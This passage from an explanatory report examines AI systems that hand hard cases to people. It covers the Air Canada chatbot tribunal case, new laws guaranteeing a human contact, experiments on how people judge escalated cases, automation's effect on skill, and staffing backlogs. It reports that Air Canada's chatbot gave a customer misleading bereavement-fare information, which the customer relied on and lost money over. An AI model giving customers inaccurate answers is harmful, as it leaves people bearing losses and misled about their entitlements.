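Of the usual triggers for handing a conversation to a person, only a rule covering bereavement fares would clearly have helped. Air Canada had material on the subject, so there was no missing content to detect. Moffatt got a clear answer and had no reason to be frustrated or ask for a person. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so its confidence score, if it had one, is unknown. Under Intercom's definition, the conversation would have counted as a resolution, at least until Moffatt went back to it.

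Moffatt also spoke to an employee by telephone that day to find out how large the discount would be, and the employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for the discount. Speaking to an employee doesn't count as escalation if the employee never sees the answer that needs checking.

Moffatt applied for the refund within a week and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay. Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that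 customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had by then borne the cost for 15 months, and had to bring a case, without a lawyer, to recover it. People also make mistakes on escalated cases, and here the tribunal made two arithmetic errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its own list of fares and taxes gives damages of $670.88.

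Few customers would do that for $650. If only one misled customer in 20 makes the company pay, the other 19 bear their own losses, and the company has less reason to be cautious, as with Doctronic's cap on claims.

### The right to reach a person

Lawmakers have mostly responded by guaranteeing customers a way to get from the chat to a person. California enacted the most detailed example in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) contains the text, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January.

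The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a human agent wherever they provide customer service, including in a chatbot. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. They may not pass a chatbot off as a human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

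An earlier version would have required human help within five minutes. Legislators extended the limit to 15 minutes, required only a good-faith effort to meet it, and added the appointment as an alternative. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, so a 40-minute wait does not necessarily break the law.

The committee that analysed the bill in April was most worried about people stuck in "chatbot purgatory" with urgent or sensitive matters, such as legal rights, disputed transactions, debts and healthcare. The final law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit-reporting agencies, and services that have a free version, so some of the people who most need to reach a person will not gain the right to do so.

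Business groups opposed the bill. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and others, argues that the requirements would be costly and could make service worse. The second claim is plausible in one respect, because customers with difficult questions will wait longer if many with simple ones ask for a person out of habit. In the example of 1,000 contacts, suppose that the 130 customers who gave up all asked for a person instead. The staff would have 430 contacts to deal with instead of 300, an increase of 43%. More customers would get help, but a company that judged its support team by deflection would record a failure, because deflection would fall from 70% to 57%.

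James Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026), published in July by the Irish station Newstalk, reported that new EU rules would soon let shoppers request human assistance. The Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) describes the right as applying to shopping by telephone. In the United States, several states have acted but Congress has not. Elliott's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) criticises Washington for leaving some consumers trapped in AI chat loops.

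These laws make one of the handover triggers, the customer's own request, compulsory. That should help the 130 customers in the example who gave up and many of the 120 who had to come back, but it does not help the 30 who believed a wrong answer. Like them, Moffatt would have had no reason to press a "speak to a person" button, even if it had been on the screen throughout.

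## Experiments on the people who receive the handed-over cases

People's average error rate from before the automation may be a poor guide to how well they will handle escalated cases. These cases tend to be harder, and more of them are abnormal because the AI decides mostly normal ones. People may also look at a case differently when they know that the AI passed it on. To use the formula for total error, an operator therefore needs to measure human errors on escalated cases while the system is running.

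Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which are often triggered by heat or wind when no animal is there. On a mixed set of images, individual volunteers were right about whether an animal was present 96.1% of the time, and an AI was right 97.2% of the time. The researchers then had the AI hand over the images with scores at which it was less reliable than a person, about 1% of the total. When new participants judged a sample of these without being told anything about the AI's decision, they were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

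The sample exaggerates the difficulty, because Bondi and colleagues chose it so that the AI was wrong on half the images. But participants also did worse on the images the AI got wrong, getting about 50% of them right, compared with about 66% of those the AI got right.

People can add value on escalated cases even when their accuracy there is low. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They estimated that people without AI help would be right 67.3% of the time on the whole collection. On statements that GPT-4o rated as equally likely to be true or false, people were right only 62% of the time. But answering "true" every time would be right 65.4% of the time on the whole collection and only half the time on the uncertain statements, so human judgment contributed more on the uncertain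 ones.

### What people learn about the handover

Bondi and colleagues tested whether the message that comes with an escalated image matters. Each of 198 participants judged 80 such images, 20 with each of four messages. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Handover not mentioned | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
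| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Telling people that an image had been handed over helped, perhaps because they inferred that it was difficult and concentrated harder. Bondi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not record how long people looked.

Showing people the AI's prediction did harm. Compared with no message, it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the prediction was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when the prediction was right. People already agreed with most of the AI's right answers, so seeing those answers could help less. The practice session may also have made people too trusting, since the AI was right on nine of its ten examples.

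The harm may be smaller in actual use. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the escalated images. If people responded to its predictions as they did in the experiment, showing the predictions would do about 0.7 points of harm instead of 1.8, and would help if the AI were right more than 63% of the time.

A later experiment found a drawback to announcing an abstention. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians decided three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few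 right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

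Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it wasn't one. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions that had a visible score. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. All the clinicians also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise.

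In that experiment the AI only gave advice, but an insurer would create a similar situation if its AI settled the vehicle damage in a claim and left the injury to a handler. The handler might then pay too little attention to the injury.

Whether to show people the AI's own view of an escalated case probably depends on how it is presented. Bondi's participants saw a verdict without a probability. Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability, which made almost no difference on the uncertain statements. They predicted that the whole system, AI and people together, would be 75.1% accurate with the probability shown and 74.8% with it hidden, and a second experiment did not detect a difference between the two. In a small pilot reported in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), guidance from a language model improved every participant's accuracy and helped people reach the right decision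 even when the model was wrong.

Which cases people receive may matter more than what they are told about the handover. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. People are worse than AI at choosing which cases to delegate. In image-classification experiments described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the best results came when the AI passed the images it was unsure of to people. People who had to decide which images to pass to the AI misjudged their own ability.

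People also contribute less as the AI improves. In the fact-checking study, GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, so handing its uncertain cases to people raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still give people some statements but would barely beat full automation.

### When more of the list is abnormal

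In the San Francisco replay, 0.76% of all mammograms showed cancer. If the AI cleared three-quarters of them, 2.2% of the rest would show cancer. Systems that learn when to defer can concentrate rare cases more. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, which appeared in 3.2% of the training films. When the systems handed over 10% of all films, those included 38% to 48% of the films with a collapsed lung.

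People tend to miss things that they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues cite experiments by Wolfe and others in which searchers missed more targets when targets made up a tenth or less of the items. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners and in mammography. Removing normal cases should therefore help readers miss fewer abnormal ones.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared readings of the same 758 Swedish mammograms in two settings. Radiologists had first read them in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancers, then read them as a single list in which half the women had cancer. They read the list again at least six weeks later with an AI's markings.

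| | Ordinary screening | List with half cancers | Same list with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

The study readers found many more cancers and raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more suspicious. But the study readers were different people, had no earlier images to compare and knew that no patient would suffer from a needless recall. A list with 2.2% cancers would be much closer to ordinary screening than to the study's list, so the effect in practice is likely to be far smaller.

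The results still show how many more false alarms might come with the gain in detection that Bernstein and colleagues assumed. Readers in the Swedish study found a net 75 more cancers than ordinary screening, which had missed 147, a gain of 51%. With the AI clearing 36% of mammograms, the San Francisco programme would need a gain of 23% to make up for the 30 cancers lost. If radiologists achieved this by becoming more suspicious, with the same trade-off between detection and false alarms as in Sweden, they would recall about 10,000 more women without cancer, while automation would have avoided only 2,444 such recalls.

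There would probably be fewer extra false alarms than this, because the first extra recalls would go to the most suspicious mammograms. But radiologists had recalled 9.3% of the women without cancer who remained on the list, and even a small rise, to 12.7%, would cancel the entire reduction in false alarms.

Pesenti and colleagues found a different response when 226 lay people sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the list was evenly mixed. They did worse on whichever kind was common, which is the opposite of the prevalence effect.

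These participants seem to have expected an even mixture. On the mostly smooth list, they called only about 57% of the images smooth. On both uneven lists, the longer their run of identical answers, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. They got no feedback that might have corrected this expectation. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the list may be uneven, but did not test this. The Swedish radiologists may have had expectations too, since people who join a reading study can guess that it contains many cancers.

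### Practice that disappears with the easy cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about what automation does to human skill, using the example of industrial plant operators. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, so an operator who was good at running the plant by hand may be a beginner again after a long period of watching a machine do it.

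Knowledge has the same problem, because people recall it more easily if they use it often and develop it by acting and seeing the results. This can go unnoticed with the first operators of an automatic plant, who learned by running one manually, but not with their successors, who lack that experience. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but these problems remained.

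Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to selective automation. A claims handler who receives 3,000 hard claims gets plenty of practice with hard claims but loses practice with easy ones, which matters if the system fails and all 10,000 come back. Bainbridge also observed that operators arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A radiologist can open a new scan without that preparation, but someone who takes over an AI agent's half-finished task may need it.

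Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who no longer see normal films regularly may lose confidence in calling a film normal, and that their threshold for doing so may drift. Trainees need normal films even more, because some radiologists consider recognising a normal film harder than spotting disease. Reading only difficult films could also be more tiring and lead to more mistakes.

At present levels of coverage, however, radiologists would still see many normal cases. ChestLink cleared only 28% of the normal films in the Danish replay. Even if AI cleared three-quarters of the San Francisco mammograms, about 98% of the rest would be free of cancer. Trainees would still lose the clearest normal examples and read fewer scans in total.

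### Mixed lists, returned cases and teaching sets

Nash and colleagues propose more frequent breaks, a mixed list of cases, or sending radiologists a random selection of normal films. Trainees could give a second report on films that the AI has cleared, or work through teaching lists of normal ones. Nash and colleagues give no test results for any of these proposals. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

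The galaxy experiment tests a mixed list only indirectly. Participants were right 75% of the time on the evenly mixed list and about 65% of the time on the lopsided ones, but the main statistical analysis found no significant overall effect of the mixture. The experiment is weak support for mixing radiologists' lists, especially because a breast-screening list can't come close to an even mixture without removing nearly all the healthy women.

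Returning cleared cases at random adds a lot of work if the aim is to restore the original mix of cases. If the San Francisco programme cleared 75% of mammograms and then returned a tenth of those to radiologists, their workload would rise by 29%, but the share of their cases with cancer would fall only from 2.2% to about 1.8%. Returned cases are more useful for practice and auditing, provided that radiologists can't tell which ones the AI had cleared.

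The answers in a teaching set are already known, so a trainee can learn at once whether a film was normal, whereas the outcome for a new patient may take months to emerge. Hospitals could include confirmed mistakes by the AI, so that trainees also learn what it tends to miss. But no set can cover faults that nobody has met yet, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

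### When 300 cases arrive for 200 places

People also need time to decide the cases they receive. Suppose a company gets 1,000 cases a day, escalates an average of 20% of them and has enough staff to decide 200. The number escalated varies by chance, typically by about 13 cases a day. Staff can't save unused time from a quiet day for a busy one, so this variation alone creates a backlog, which would average roughly 150 cases after 250 working days.

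Suppose a distribution shift raises the share of cases escalated to 30%. The company can let the extra 100 cases wait, lower the threshold so that the AI decides them, ask staff to work faster, or bring in more people. The table uses assumed error rates. The AI is wrong on 0.2% of the cases above its usual threshold and 10% of the next 100, and people are wrong on 3% of escalated cases, or 5% if they rush.

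| | AI decides | People decide | Left waiting | Expected errors that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 800 | 200 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Shift, extra cases wait | 700 | 200 | 100 | 7.4 |
| Shift, lower threshold | 800 | 200 | 0 | 17.4 |
| Shift, staff rush | 700 | 300 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Shift, more staff | 700 | 300 | 0 | 10.4 |

The table leaves out the harm from delay and the errors still to come, which is the only reason letting cases wait looks best. After ten working days, 1,000 cases would be waiting, and a new one would take a week to reach the front of the queue. If the escalation rate then returned to 20%, the backlog would remain, because new cases would again fill all 200 places.

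Lowering the threshold more than doubles the errors, but this is easy to overlook because the escalation rate returns to its usual 20%. Bondi and colleagues capped the share of images handed over when choosing their thresholds, to reflect limited staff. An operator who reset the thresholds under the same cap after a shift in the data would automatically accept more errors to keep the escalation rate down.

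Counting cases can also overstate how much time the company has to spare. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would cut human review from 302 hours a month to 3. The 302 hours assume about ten seconds per image, but the researchers estimated that an easy image takes only one second. On that basis, people would need only about 33 hours to review everything, so the system would save about 30 hours a month rather than 300. If a shift's cases take unusually long to decide, the company's staff may not manage even 200 a day.

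With 250 places, the backlog would reach 500 cases during the same ten-day shift, and the company could work through it in another ten working days. On ordinary days, staff could use the 50 spare places to review a random sample of the cases the AI had cleared, which would give them practice with easy cases and audit the AI's decisions. A manager will be inclined to cancel these reviews first when escalations rise, but a shift can also make the AI wrong on cases where it is still confident, and only these reviews would find those mistakes.
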